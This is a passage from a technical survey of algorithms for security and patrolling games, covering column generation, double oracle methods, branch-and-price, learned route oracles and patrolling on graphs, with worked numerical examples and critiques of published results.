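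They tested the method on random street networks, designed after talks with the Italian State Police, with 20 to 120 targets. The average time to generate the joint plans was usually under 20 seconds, even with 120 targets. Almost all the computing time went into listing the individual routes. This step became so slow that the program could evaluate fewer and fewer sets of posts within its one-hour limit.

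Column generation can also handle an attacker who sees part of the night's patrol. In an example from Xu and colleagues, two guards protect two of four targets, and the attacker learns whether target 1 has a guard before choosing where to strike. Without this information, the defender does best to protect targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, for an expected payoff of 0. If the guards achieve this coverage by always protecting either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4, the attacker can infer the whole patrol and the defender's payoff drops to −4/3. Mixing all six pairs in suitable proportions gives the same coverage but a payoff of −8/9. The best strategy always puts a guard at target 1, so the attacker learns nothing from observing it, and gives a payoff of −1/3.

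Accounting for leaks makes the pricing step harder. What the attacker learns at one target depends on which other targets the same patrol covers, so prizes must be assigned to pairs of targets. Xu and colleagues prove that finding the best patrol is then NP-hard, even without routing constraints, when the guards can protect any targets they like. The problem remains manageable if only a few targets can leak. In their simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards, the exact method took about three minutes per game on average. A leak in these games reduced the defender's payoff roughly half as much when the defender planned for it as when the defender ignored it.

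### When the attacker also has too many actions

So far the program has listed all the attacker's actions, with one constraint for each target. If the attacker instead chooses a set of targets or a path, the list becomes too long to write out. For example, an attacker who strikes ten of forty targets has about 850 million options.

The *double oracle* method uses column generation's approach for both players, not only the defender. It keeps a short list of actions for each player and solves the game restricted to these lists. One best-response oracle then finds the defender's best route against the attacker's current mixed strategy, and another finds the attacker's best action against the defender's. The method adds both to the lists and repeats until neither oracle finds an improvement.

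The loss in the small game is no longer an upper bound on the true loss, because the attacker's list is also incomplete. Instead, the attacker's oracle gives an upper bound by computing the best response to the current patrol, and the defender's oracle gives a lower bound by computing the best response to the current attack. The difference between these bounds is the *exploitability* of the pair of strategies, the total that the two players could still gain by deviating.

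Suppose both lists in the three-target example start with only A. The patrol at A intercepts the attack on A, so the small game has a loss of 0. The attacker's oracle finds B, which gives an upper bound of 6. In the second round, the attacker strikes B, and the defender's oracle finds the B–C loop. The bounds are still 0 and 6. In the third round, both lists have two actions and the small game has a loss of 3.75. Neither oracle can improve on this, so the method ends without adding C to the attacker's list.

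An oracle's problem can be easy to solve even when there are very many possible actions. For example, if the attacker strikes ten targets and the losses add up, the best response is to strike the ten targets with the largest $v_i(1-c_i)$.

### Contested route planning

*Contested Route Planning* (Černý, Iyengar and Kroer, 2025) applies the double oracle to road networks of realistic size. Its game reverses the roles in a patrolling game. The player who moves, Blue, is a supply vehicle trying to get from one place to another, and the opponent, Red, strikes road segments in advance. Red has a budget, and the amount a strike uses depends on the segment. Blue tries to minimize the route's travel time plus a penalty for each struck segment on it, and Red tries to maximize this total.

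Blue's oracle is a shortest-path search, in which the length of each segment is its travel time plus its penalty times the probability that Red strikes it. Standard algorithms solve this quickly. Red's oracle is a *knapsack problem*, the choice of the most valuable items within a weight limit. Each segment is an item whose weight is its price and whose value is its penalty times the probability that Blue uses it. (The formula that Černý and colleagues print also adds the travel time to this value, but Blue pays that whether or not Red strikes.)

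Finding an equilibrium is NP-hard because the knapsack problem is a special case. If the network is a single road, Blue has no choice of route, so finding the equilibrium means finding Red's best set of segments. Any knapsack problem can be written this way.

In a patrolling game, the mover's oracle is the hard one instead. A patrol must collect as much value as possible within a distance limit, whereas a supply vehicle only has to keep a total small. The attacker's oracle is trivial when there is one attack.

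Černý and colleagues tested three trips on OpenStreetMap data, with Red's budget between 1 and 6. The penalty was 3 for a bridge and 1 for any other segment, and they stopped when the exploitability fell to 0.1. To compare plans, they calculated the probability that the vehicle gets through, assuming a strike stops it with probability 0.5 at a bridge and 0.2 elsewhere.

| Trip | Junctions | Road segments | Computing time | Gets through, fastest route, budget 6 | Gets through, equilibrium, budget 6 |
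|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miramar to Carlsbad, California | 10,440 | 28,316 | 2–9 seconds | 3% | 70% |
| Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad, California | 56,410 | 158,676 | 20–84 seconds | 1.6% | 29% |
| Kramatorsk to Niu-York, Ukraine | 5,730 | 18,110 | 1–3 seconds | 8% | 71% |

The largest network took at most 140 rounds, although it has an enormous number of possible paths. Černý and colleagues wrote both oracles themselves in unoptimised Python.

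The gain over a fixed route is large enough that most objections to the set-up would not overturn it, but the percentages are less reliable. The equilibrium minimises the sum of time and penalties rather than maximising the chance of getting through. On the Miramar trip, a plan made for a Red budget of 1 gets through 50% of the time when the budget is really 2, and 55% when it is 3. If Red were trying to stop as many vehicles as possible, a larger budget could not make it less successful. The same plan gets through only 38% of the time against a budget of 6, so underestimating Red can substantially lower the chance of getting through.

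These run times are little help in predicting how long a patrolling game of the same size would take, because Blue's easy shortest-path search would become an orienteering problem. The finding that a small list of routes was enough on a real road network does carry over.

### Players with different payoffs

If the attacker values targets differently from the defender, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium needs one linear program for each target $t$:

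$$\max_x\ U_d(x,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_a(x,t) \ge U_a(x,i) \ \text{ for every target } i, \qquad \sum_r x_r = 1, \qquad x_r \ge 0.$$

This is the target-by-target search from the reserve example, where the program for B gave a loss of 2.73 and the program for A gave a loss of 5.45.

Column generation solves each program, with a change to the prizes. Protecting a rival target makes it less attractive and helps keep the attacker at $t$, so rival targets have nonnegative prizes. Protecting $t$ reduces the damage there but may drive the attacker away, so its prize can be negative.

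In the variant with one-way roads, the defender loses 2 under automatic protection, and the dual variables of the program for C give prizes of 0 at A, 6 at B and −6 at C. The trip to A and the full loop both collect 0, so neither improves the solution. If the crew may skip checks, the search finds a loop that skips the check at C and collects 6. The next solution then has a loss of 1.89, as in the earlier comparison. Routing software that assumes that all prizes are positive, or that a vehicle must inspect every place it passes, would miss this route.

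With several types of attacker, the planner must guess which target each type will strike, and the guesses multiply. Forty targets and six types give about four billion combinations. The usual answer is a single *mixed-integer program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For one type of attacker, it has a variable $a_i$ that is 1 if the attacker strikes target $i$ and 0 otherwise, and it maximises the defender's payoff $d$ subject to

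$$d \le U_d(x,i) + M(1-a_i), \qquad 0 \le g - U_a(x,i) \le M(1-a_i), \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1.$$

Here $g$ is the attacker's payoff, and $M$ is large enough that the constraints do not bind for any target the attacker does not strike.

A solver starts by allowing fractions for the $a_i$, which gives an optimistic bound on $d$. It then tries values of individual variables in a search tree and abandons any branch whose bound is worse than a solution it has already found. *Branch-and-price* is this tree search with column generation at every node.

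The optimistic bound can be very poor. In the reserve example, with $M = 10$, the fractional solution gives the defender a payoff of +3.33, although no outcome is better than 0 and the true value is −2.73. This happens because the fractional solution places one third of the attacker at each target, so the $M$ terms partly relax all the constraints at once.

### ASPEN and its bounds

*Security Games with Arbitrary Schedules* (Jain, Kardes and colleagues, 2010) presents ASPEN, a branch-and-price program for scheduling US air marshals. Each marshal flies one schedule of several flights, and no flight gets more than one marshal. A problem with 100 flights, three flights per schedule and ten marshals can have 100,000 schedules, and there are more than 10^40 ways to choose ten of them.

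ASPEN generates these combinations one at a time. Its pricing step solves a network flow problem in which each schedule is a path from a source to a sink and the flights along it carry prizes. This is harder than an ordinary network flow problem because no flight can get two marshals. The network must also include every schedule. Patrols with a distance limit have too many schedules to list, so a planner would keep ASPEN's tree search but replace the network with a route search.

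Jain and colleagues found that the standard fractional bounds worked badly. They replaced them with a bound from a simplified game that ignores most of the scheduling constraints. The same idea works by hand in the reserve example:

1. Assume that the patrol can protect any two targets a night. Whatever the defender does, the attacker can then gain at least 1.62.
2. If the attacker strikes A, this gain means that A has coverage of at most 67.6%, so the defender loses at least 3.24. For B and C, the corresponding figure is 1.62.
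3. Solve the exact program for B. The loss is 2.73.
4. C might still do better, so solve its program too. With the two maximal routes it has no solution, because the attacker always prefers B.
5. An attack on A costs at least 3.24, which is worse than 2.73, so there is no need to solve the program for A.

In games with 200 flights, 600 two-flight schedules and ten marshals, ASPEN generated 126 columns on average, compared with 1,532 for ordinary branch-and-price, whose runs Jain and colleagues cut off after 30 minutes. ASPEN was also up to six times as fast as the earlier program that chose coverage probabilities first, even on two-flight schedules, for which that program is correct. On harder games with 1,000 schedules of up to five flights and up to 20 marshals, ASPEN needed between about 450 and 1,100 columns, and the slowest cases took hours. With ten marshals, these games have about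 $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible combinations of schedules.

### Tighter formulations

Lagos, Ordóñez and Labbé (2017), in *A Branch and Price Algorithm for a Stackelberg Security Game*, tried a formulation that needs no $M$. With one type of attacker, its fractional solution is already the exact answer, so the search tree has a single node. But its linear program is much larger, with a variable for each pair of a patrol and a target, and the slower steps can outweigh the benefit of the exact bound. On 500 random games with a two-hour limit, it solved 87.6%, whereas column generation on the formulation with $M$ solved 94.2%, despite needing 138 nodes on average. The formulation without $M$ was up to about five times as fast when there were eight or ten patrol units.

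Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues keep the smaller formulation but sharpen its constraints. When the attacker strikes some target $j$ other than $i$, the old constraint for $i$ adds the same large $M$ whichever target $j$ is. Their new one adds only as much as that particular $j$ can require:

$$d \;\le\; U_d(x,i) + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j \, \max_r \bigl(U_d(r,j) - U_d(r,i)\bigr),$$

where $U_d(r,j)$ is the defender's payoff if the patrol drives route $r$ and the attacker strikes $j$. There is a matching inequality for the attacker's payoff. In the reserve example with the two maximal routes, the smallest valid values of $M$ lower the fractional bound from 3.33 to 1.48, and the new inequalities lower it to 0. That is still well above −2.73, but the solver no longer expects the defender to profit from being attacked.

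They tested this on the fixed-budget game from the previous section, where the pricing step is a knapsack problem. The games had 20 to 40 targets, two to six types of attacker and random payoffs. Within one hour, the new formulation solved 98% of them and the old one about 90%. Among the games solved in time, the new formulation needed 18.7% of the old one's computing time and about half as many columns. *Novel valid inequalities and branch-and-price for Stackelberg security games* (2025), the published version of this work, likewise reports that computing time fell to less than a fifth. ASPEN handled 200 flights, far more than 40 targets, but only one type of attacker.

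The costs in their game do not depend on geography. If they came from travel distances, they would depend on the order of the visits, and the knapsack problem would become an orienteering problem again. The new inequalities would still be valid, but the speed-up might differ.

### When the computation is slow

When a run converges slowly, the upper bound stays the same for many rounds or falls by ever smaller amounts. The attack probabilities also jump from one round to the next, as in the four-round run above, where the attacker moved entirely from B to C. The lower bound can fall between rounds, so the planner should keep the best one found so far.

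Better starting routes help a little. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues found that starting with one route was slightly slower than starting with 40 or 80, and settled on one per target. A short list can also make a branch of the search tree look infeasible when it isn't. If {A} is the only route in the reserve example, the program for an attack on A has no solution, since the attacker prefers B, but adding the loop gives it one. Before abandoning such a branch, the solver has to search for a route that would make it feasible. A longer starting list usually avoids the problem.

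Another common remedy is *smoothing*, in which the route search uses an average of the current attack probabilities and the best earlier ones to make them change more gradually. In the zero-sum game, the average of two attack vectors is also an attack vector, so the lower bound stays valid. Smoothing has helped little in security games, although earlier work on machine scheduling and vehicle routing reported speed-ups of up to five times. Lagos and colleagues saw one game finish in about 45 rounds instead of 50, with no real saving in total time. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues found no significant benefit at any setting, and the most extreme setting made things worse. Stopping once the gap between the bounds is acceptably small is simpler and more reliable.

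If the linear program takes moments and the route search takes minutes, pricing is the bottleneck. Any route that protects more than $w$ improves the list, so the search need not find the best one. Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues first try a greedy rule that picks targets by prize per unit of cost, and run the exact search only when the rule finds nothing. Lagos and colleagues also tried a greedy rule, but they solved slightly fewer games with it than with the exact search alone. A greedy rule helps only if it is much faster than the exact search and usually finds a route that protects more than $w$. The next section covers heuristic and learned route searches.

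The exact search matters most in the last round, because only it can show that no better route exists. If the solver stops early but has proved that no route collects more than $U$, the value under attack minus $U$ is still a valid lower bound on the loss. Heuristics give no such bound, so a planner who uses only heuristics knows what the current patrol loses but not how much better another patrol could be.

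Each search can add several routes to the program, each as a new column. In the tests of Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues, adding one column per round was faster than adding five or ten, because the extra columns made the program larger without helping much. Their knapsack searches were fast, however. When each search takes minutes, keeping every improving route it finds probably makes more sense.

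Loose bounds are a problem of the tree search, so they do not arise when a zero-sum game is solved as a single program. A planner can recognize them by a large gap in value between the fractional solution at the root and the best patrol found, followed by a tree that keeps growing while the best patrol stays the same. In the slow cases that Bustamante-Faúndez and colleagues examined, the solver's main difficulty was lowering the optimistic bound, not finding a better patrol. To tighten the bounds, the planner can use the smallest valid $M$ for each constraint, add the new inequalities, or take bounds from a game without routing constraints, as ASPEN does. With a single type of attacker, solving one program per target avoids $M$, and the programs can run on separate computers.

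## Approximate and learned methods for finding routes

When an exact route search takes too long, a greedy rule or a trained neural network can find routes instead, but neither gives the planner a lower bound on the loss.

### What an imperfect route search costs

Suppose the search always returns a route whose prize is within $\epsilon_1$ of the largest possible. Column generation stops when the search finds no route with a prize above $w$, the largest prize of any listed route. Every feasible route then has a prize of at most $w + \epsilon_1$, so the patrol loses at most $\epsilon_1$ more than the best possible patrol.

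Approximation algorithms usually guarantee a fraction of the best prize instead, which is much weaker here. At the equilibrium of the three-target example, the value under attack is 7.5 and both routes protect 3.75. A search guaranteed to find at least half of the best prize could return one of these routes even if another route protected 7.5, so the lower bound on the loss is zero.

Most heuristics don't guarantee how close their route is to the best one. In the earlier run, when the list holds one trip each to A, B and C, the loss is 3.87 and each trip has a prize of 1.94 against the current attack. A greedy search that takes A first has no distance left for anything else, so it returns the trip to A and the procedure stops. The planner subtracts 1.94 from the value under attack, 5.81, gets an apparent lower bound of 3.87, and concludes that the patrol is optimal. But the B–C loop collects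 3.87, so the correct lower bound is 1.94, and the exploitability is also 1.94 rather than zero.

The heuristic produced a patrol only 0.12 worse than the optimum of 3.75, but it greatly weakened the evidence about how good that patrol is.

A heuristic can return a route that does worse than the defender's current patrol. An exact search never does this, because it also considers the routes in the current mixture. Adding a bad route to the list only takes extra memory and time, since the linear program gives it probability zero. But a bad route can make the method stop too early, because the stopping test checks whether the two players' gains from switching sum to less than a tolerance. Suppose the defender's list holds the trips to A and B, the attacker's list holds attacks on A and B, and the small game has a loss of 3.75. An attack on C, which nobody visits, would gain 4, so the attacker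 can improve by 0.25. If the defender's search returns the trip to C, which protects nothing against the current attack, the defender's gain from switching is −3.75. The two gains sum to −3.5, which is below any tolerance, so the method stops even though the attacker can still improve.

### Greedy routes on a smaller map

Rangers may have to cover thousands of square miles, and a map detailed enough to guide them on foot has hundreds or thousands of cells. Most of those cells hold few animals. An attacker who can expect a payoff of $L$ elsewhere will not bother with a cell worth less than $L$, even an unguarded one, so the planner can drop such cells from the game. Unfortunately nobody knows $L$ before solving it. Basak, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Combining Graph Contraction and Strategy Generation for Green Security Games*, get around this by guessing which cells matter and checking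 the guess:

1. Build greedy routes by adding targets in descending order of value until the distance runs out. If these routes cover the top $K$ targets, start with the top $K+1$.
2. Remove all other cells from the map and join the remaining ones by shortcuts, each as long as the shortest path through the removed cells. This keeps the shortest distance between any two remaining cells.
3. Solve the game on the small map.
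4. If the attacker would do better at a cell outside the small map, add at least one more target and repeat. Otherwise stop.

In the three-target example, the greedy route covers A, so the small map has A and B. Its solution has a loss of 3.75, but C is unguarded and worth 4, so an attack there would cause a larger loss. After the planner adds C to the map, the defender visits it on the loop with B, and the loss is still 3.75. If C were worth 3.7, the planner could have left it out.

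This procedure is exact if step 3 is exact. On grids with 25 targets and two patrols, it matched the payoff of the full linear program and took 0.6 seconds instead of 14. For larger maps, listing every route on the small map exhausted the 16 GB of memory that Basak and colleagues allowed, so they used column generation with a greedy route search. The search goes through the targets in order of prize and inserts each one where it adds the least distance, skipping any that would break the limit. It then repeats this with 99 random orders and keeps the best result.

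They tested choosing the starting routes with either the same greedy search or a single out-and-back trip to each target. Each row below is an average over 20 random games, and a higher payoff is better for the defender.

| Targets | Payoff, greedy start | Payoff, out-and-back start | Seconds, greedy start | Seconds, out-and-back start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.88 | 7.19 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 5.82 | 7.64 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
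| 100 | 6.19 | 7.24 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 6.50 | 6.66 | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| 200, of which 80% nearly worthless | 8.61 | 7.71 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

The exact payoff at 25 targets is 7.70. The starting routes affect only the speed of an exact search, but they change the greedy search's answer, by almost a third at 50 targets, because the greedy search cannot always find the routes missing from a poor start. Neither start is reliably better, as the last row shows. A planner using a heuristic search should probably run it from several starting lists and keep the patrol with the smallest loss. The exact loss is easy to compute when there is one attack.

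The payoffs are harder to interpret than the times. In this model the defender gets 0 for a protected target and loses the target's value for an unprotected one, yet all the reported payoffs are positive. The ranking of the methods is clear, but "7% below the optimum" may not mean much on this scale. There is also no exact benchmark above 25 targets. On elevation and animal data from a conservation area in Southeast Asia, the method handled 1,000 cells of 50 by 50 metres in 18 seconds, keeping 100 of them in the final small map, but it is unknown how far those patrols are from optimal.

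Shrinking the game is an older idea. Basilico and Gatti describe their *Automated Abstractions for Patrolling Security Games* as the first study of it for security games. *Digger*, a later contraction algorithm for patrolling, was motivated by the claim that earlier reductions ignore the adversarial features of the graph. For interdiction games, where the defender tries to stop an attacker who moves through a network, *Dynamic graph reduction optimization technique for interdiction games* reports solution times a hundred times shorter on grids of up to tens of thousands of points, with no change to the defender's equilibrium payoff. The planner therefore keeps the bounds, which even a good heuristic may not provide.

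### A double oracle that checks its responses

Li and colleagues build the possibility of bad responses into the double oracle. Their method for approximate oracles, CCDOA, works as follows:

1. Start with a few routes for the defender and a few vectors of attack probabilities for the attacker.
2. Solve the game restricted to these lists.
3. Find an approximately best route against the attacker's mixture, and an approximately best attack vector against the defender's.
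4. Compare each response with the value of the small game. If a response does not improve on it, discard the response and put an action from that player's current mixture in its place.
5. Add the responses that passed to the lists.
6. Add up what the two players would gain by switching to their responses. Stop if the total is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$; otherwise return to step 2.

The replacement in step 4 corrects the stopping test. Every action in an equilibrium mixture does equally well against the opponent, so the substitute has a gain of zero. In the example above, the trip to C would count as 0 instead of −3.75, the total would be 0.25, and the method would continue for any tolerance below 0.25.

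With exact oracles, step 4 is unnecessary and the method is called CCDO. It differs from the ordinary double oracle only in its stopping rule. The ordinary double oracle stops only when neither list grows, which may never happen when the attacker has infinitely many options.

CCDO-RL, the practical version, trains neural networks as oracles. Its printed pseudocode discards bad responses but does not replace them, so it still has the flaw in the stopping test. The released code may handle this differently.

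### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Li and colleagues prove that with exact oracles and a positive tolerance $\epsilon$, the method stops after finitely many rounds, and neither player can then gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing strategy. If the oracles' responses are within $\epsilon_1$ of the best response for the defender and $\epsilon_2$ for the attacker, the method still stops, and the bound becomes $\epsilon + \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$.

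The search eventually runs out of new routes because there are finitely many. There are infinitely many attack vectors, but they lie in a compact set, so new ones must eventually fall close to old ones. Since the payoff is continuous, the attacker gains little from a vector close to one already on the list, so the search stops.

The theorem also covers a tolerance of zero, but that part seems to be wrong. According to the theorem, the method stops after finitely many rounds if the attacker's response always misses the best one by at least some fixed amount, and if the method runs forever, the attacker's error goes to zero. Suppose a game has one route, and the attacker picks a number between 0 and 1 and wants it as small as possible. An attacker's oracle that returns 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each time moving halfway to 0.5, improves in every round, so the method never stops. Its answers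 always miss the best one, 0, by more than 0.5, and they converge to 0.5, which is not an equilibrium. The proof reuses an argument that works only if exact responses are added to the attacker's list. This doesn't matter to planners, since nobody needs a tolerance of zero.

The more serious limit is that $\epsilon_1$ is unknown for a trained network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that approximation algorithms for routing problems have performance guarantees, but heuristics and reinforcement learning don't. The planner can therefore use the theorem to work out how errors add up, but not how large they are.

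### The patrolling experiment

In CCDO-RL, each entry on the defender's list is a neural network. It reads a map with the location, value and estimated attack probability of every target, and builds a route one stop at a time. Reinforcement learning trains the network by making choices that led to valuable routes more likely. The attacker has a similar network, which sets the attack probabilities. Unlike column generation, a trained network can produce a route for a new map immediately. However, the equilibrium gives the odds of choosing each network, so presumably the same odds apply to every map, whereas the three-target example shows how much the right odds depend on the local values.

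Li and colleagues trained their networks on 10,000 maps, in separate runs for 20 and 50 targets. With 20 targets, exploitability fell to 0.03 within 25 rounds. With 50 targets, it reached 0.13 after 12 rounds, which took about nine hours. In each of those 12 rounds, training the defender's network took 26 minutes, training the attacker's took four to five minutes, and solving the small game for its equilibrium took under two seconds.

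They then tested the patrols on 100 of the training maps and 100 new ones against the attacker from CCDO-RL. The baselines were a greedy heuristic and "plain RL", the same kind of route network trained against random changes in the attack probabilities. The table gives the average value protected ± the standard deviation.

| Maps | Greedy | Plain RL | CCDO-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 targets, training maps | 2.64 ± 1.03 | 2.71 ± 0.90 | 2.75 ± 0.87 |
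| 20 targets, new maps | 2.43 ± 0.98 | 2.50 ± 0.95 | 2.56 ± 0.92 |
| 50 targets, training maps | 4.53 ± 1.84 | 4.80 ± 2.18 | 5.01 ± 1.91 |
| 50 targets, new maps | 4.19 ± 1.69 | 4.26 ± 2.17 | 4.70 ± 1.94 |

CCDO-RL had the best result in every row. Against random attack probabilities, it also beat plain RL in three of the four settings, but on the 20-target training maps it scored 2.75 to plain RL's 2.81. On larger maps, using networks trained on 50 targets, CCDO-RL protected 8.42 at 100 targets, compared with 7.71 for the greedy rule. At 200 targets, CCDO-RL was barely ahead of the greedy rule, 11.07 to 11.01, while plain RL protected 9.24.

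Most of the spread in scores comes from differences between maps, and at 20 targets it is much larger than the gaps between methods. With 100 maps, the standard error of each average is about 0.09, more than twice the 0.04 by which CCDO-RL beats plain RL on the training maps. If the methods ran on the same 100 maps, as they appear to have done, the right test is a paired one that compares them map by map, which Li and colleagues do not report. Even if the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.95 across maps, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.03, so a gap of 0.04 would still be weak evidence. The gap of 0.44 on new 50-target maps is more convincing. A paired test would probably confirm it, but would not measure how much the result varies between training runs.

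Li and colleagues argue that improvements in routing problems matter to businesses even though they are usually small, sometimes below 1%. That is fair for delivery costs, but for a ranger unit, a gain of 1.5% is surely smaller than the error in the target values.

Exploitability is defined by each player's true best response, but the 0.03 measured for CCDO-RL appears to use the responses that its networks find. If so, it is a lower limit on the true exploitability. For example, if the route network collects 97% of the best possible value on a typical 20-target map, with a reward of 2.75, its shortfall $\epsilon_1$ is about 0.08. The true exploitability could then be almost four times the reported figure, before counting any error by the attacker's network.

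With 20 targets, the best responses of both the attacker and the defender could have been computed exactly. Trying the eight attack vectors identified earlier gives the attacker's exact best response to any patrol. For the defender, there are about a million subsets of targets, and a standard dynamic program finds the shortest tour through each in about 400 million steps, which takes seconds. Scanning the subsets whose tours fit within the limit then gives the best route. Column generation with these two exact searches would give the exact equilibrium of each test map, and the 2.75 could be compared with the best achievable value. At 50 targets there are far too many subsets, but trying the eight attack vectors still gives the attacker's exact best response.

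They would also make the test fairer. All three patrols in the table faced an attacker trained against CCDO-RL, so the baselines may have scored better than they would against an attacker who targets their weak spots. A planner wants to know how each patrol does against the attack vector that is worst for it. The scores also measure protected value, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Learned patrols when the attacker's behaviour is uncertain

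A planner may have a model of how poachers behave but be unsure of its parameters. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security*, Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2021) choose the patrol that minimises the worst-case *regret*. Regret is the difference between what the best patrol for the true parameters would have achieved and what the chosen patrol achieves.

Suppose the reserve in the three-target example has poachers who do not react to patrols. Either 30% or 70% of attacks fall on A, with the rest on B, and the planner doesn't know which. If the patrol goes to A with probability $p$, the expected loss is $3 + 1.2p$ in the first case and $7 - 5.2p$ in the second. The lowest possible losses are 3 and 1.8, so the regrets are $1.2p$ and $5.2(1-p)$.

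| | Minimises worst loss | Minimises worst regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nights with a patrol at A | 62.5% | 81.25% |
| Loss if 30% of attacks fall on A | 3.75 | 3.98 |
| Loss if 70% of attacks fall on A | 3.75 | 2.78 |
| Worst regret | 1.95 | 0.98 |

The regret patrol has a slightly higher worst loss but does much better in the second case. It is suitable only if the poachers don't adapt, because an attacker who watched this patrol would strike B and gain 4.88.

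In the model of Xu and colleagues, poachers react to patrols according to a fixed rule. Patrols in one month make a poacher less likely to set snares in the same square kilometre the next month and more likely to set them in neighbouring squares. The uncertain parameters describe how attractive each square is to poachers. The rangers aim to have as much wildlife as possible left at the end of the planning period.

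Their algorithm, MIRROR, is a double oracle in which the defender's opponent, "nature", picks the parameters that maximize the defender's regret. Measuring regret requires the best patrol for those parameters, so nature's oracle trains a second patrol policy while it searches for them. Both oracles use reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues found that a policy trained for one set of parameters sometimes performed worse on that set than a policy trained for another, so in each round they perturb the parameters, train a policy for each variation and add all of these policies to the list. MIRROR keeps bad responses, which CCDO-RL discards, because Xu and colleagues argue that the equilibrium solver will not use them and that evaluating a policy takes little computation compared with training one.

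The tests of MIRROR used a simulator based on poaching records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, with 25 to 100 squares and 30 trials per setting. MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every setting, and its lead grew as the planning period got longer. The comparison is fair because all the methods faced the same parameter settings and rival policies. But the reported regrets are probably too low, because the "best" policy for each parameter setting was only the best that some method had found, and the worst parameters were only the worst of those tested. The proof that MIRROR converges also assumes that both oracles return true best responses, and the perturbations are meant to compensate when they don't.

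MIRROR also does not plan routes. Its policies divide a monthly budget of effort among the squares, and no constraint ensures that rangers starting from a base could patrol the squares in those proportions. With a distance limit, each policy would have to choose a mixture of feasible routes every month, which would require solving the orienteering problem inside an already slow training loop. Xu and colleagues consider 5 to 15 hours of computing per month acceptable, since rangers typically plan once a month.

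*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) applies the same approach to a richer model of the attacker. It starts from a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. The attacker's oracle then searches for the distribution of poaching that is worst for the current patrols. Computing the expected payoff against such a distribution requires sampling, which is difficult in many dimensions, so the method has sampling error in addition to the error in the responses.

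Both methods cap the number of rounds to save time, with MIRROR running at most ten. If a run reaches the cap while the responses are still improving, the tolerance $\epsilon$ in the convergence theorems does not apply to the result. The planner can still use the patrol, but should check how much each player gained in the last round. A small gain is not a reliable sign of equilibrium if the oracle is weak.

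## When the attacker also chooses the moment of attack

So far, we have assumed that one visit protects a target for the whole night. In practice, a break-in or a poaching trip takes time, and a patrol stops it only by arriving while it is under way. A crew that checks B at nine and drives on will not stop an attack there at midnight. The planner therefore has to choose when and in what order to visit targets, as well as which ones to visit.

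Suppose the patrol in the three-target example covers one unit of distance per hour, so that the limit of 10 becomes a ten-hour night, and every attack must begin and end within the night. If an attack takes 6.5 hours or more, the best patrol still goes to A on 62.5% of nights and loses 3.75. This is because the crew on the B–C loop can leave half an hour late, reach B after 3.5 hours and C after 6.5, and catch any attack at either place, whenever it began.

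If an attack takes four hours, a crew that drives to A can wait there for two hours, long enough to catch any attack on A. A crew that drives only to B can wait there for four hours and catch any attack on B. The loop leaves almost no time for waiting, so a crew that reaches B first misses an attack on B in the last four hours of the night and an attack on C in the first four. If the attacker chooses the start or the end of the night with equal probability, an attack on either target succeeds against the loop half the time. The loop therefore protects B and C no better than choosing one of them with equal probability and spending the night there. The best patrol is then the one found earlier for a crew that needed an extra unit of time at each stop, with a loss of 3.87.

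If an attack takes less than four hours, the attacker can strike A as the shift begins and leave before any patrol can get there. The loss is then 10 regardless of the probabilities assigned to the patrol routes, because every patrol starts from the same base at a known hour. Overlapping shifts or crews that start from different places would help.

### Patrols that the attacker cannot see

Alpern and colleagues avoid the problem of the base by letting the patrol start anywhere. In their patrolling game, an attack takes $m$ consecutive periods at one node. A shift lasts $T$ periods, and in each period the patroller moves to a neighbouring node or stays put. The *value* $V$ of the game is the probability that the patrol intercepts the attack when both sides play optimally. In the *one-off* version, the walk may start and end at any node. In the *periodic* version, the patroller repeats the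 same walk every $T$ periods, so the walk must end at or next to the node where it began.

One of their small graphs has five rooms, with corridors 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5. Let $T = m = 3$, so an attack lasts the whole shift and only the set of visited rooms matters. In the one-off game, the patroller walks 2–1–3 with probability 2/5, and 2–4–5, 3–4–5 and 1–4–5 with probability 1/5 each. The patroller then visits each room with probability 3/5. No strategy can guarantee a higher probability, because a walk visits at most three of the five rooms and the attacker can pick a room at random.

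In the periodic game, the value falls to 1/3. Rooms 2, 3 and 5 are two steps apart from one another, so no round trip of three periods includes two of them, and the attacker can limit the patroller to 1/3 by picking one of the three at random. The patroller achieves 1/3 by choosing with equal probability among the triangle 1–2–4, the triangle 1–3–4 and the corridor 4–5. Having to repeat the walk nearly halves the patroller's chance of catching the attacker here.

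The argument works on any graph. If there are $I$ nodes so far apart that no patrol can intercept simultaneous attacks on two of them, then $V \le 1/I$. If there are $J$ patrols that together cover every node, each returning to its own nodes often enough to intercept any attack there, then $V \ge 1/J$. When $I = J$, the game is solved, with $V = 1/I$.

For several families of graphs, Alpern and colleagues have exact values in the one-off game:

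- If a closed walk can visit each of the $n$ nodes exactly once, $V = m/n$, the upper limit for any graph. The patroller follows this loop from a random starting point.
- If $b$ wings open off one lobby, $V = m/(2b)$, because every second period goes on crossing the lobby.
- If $n$ rooms lie in a row and $n \le m+1$, $V = m/(2(n-1))$. The patroller walks back and forth, and the attacker strikes one of the two ends.

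These values hold up to the attack length at which the patroller always wins. Alpern and colleagues suggest that building designers include one such loop. In their model, it brings the value to its upper limit, so extra corridors do not raise it further.

Longer rows are harder. For six rooms with $T = 5$ and $m = 3$, the one-off value is 3/8. The attacker chooses with equal probability among eight attacks: three at each end room (one for each possible starting time) and one at each of the two middle rooms, in the middle of the shift. An attacker who chose the time at random, independently of the room, would be intercepted with probability 13/30, so matching the time to the room lowers the probability of interception by about six percentage points. Papadaki and colleagues solved the row of rooms completely in 2016, but the solution is very complicated even for this simple graph.

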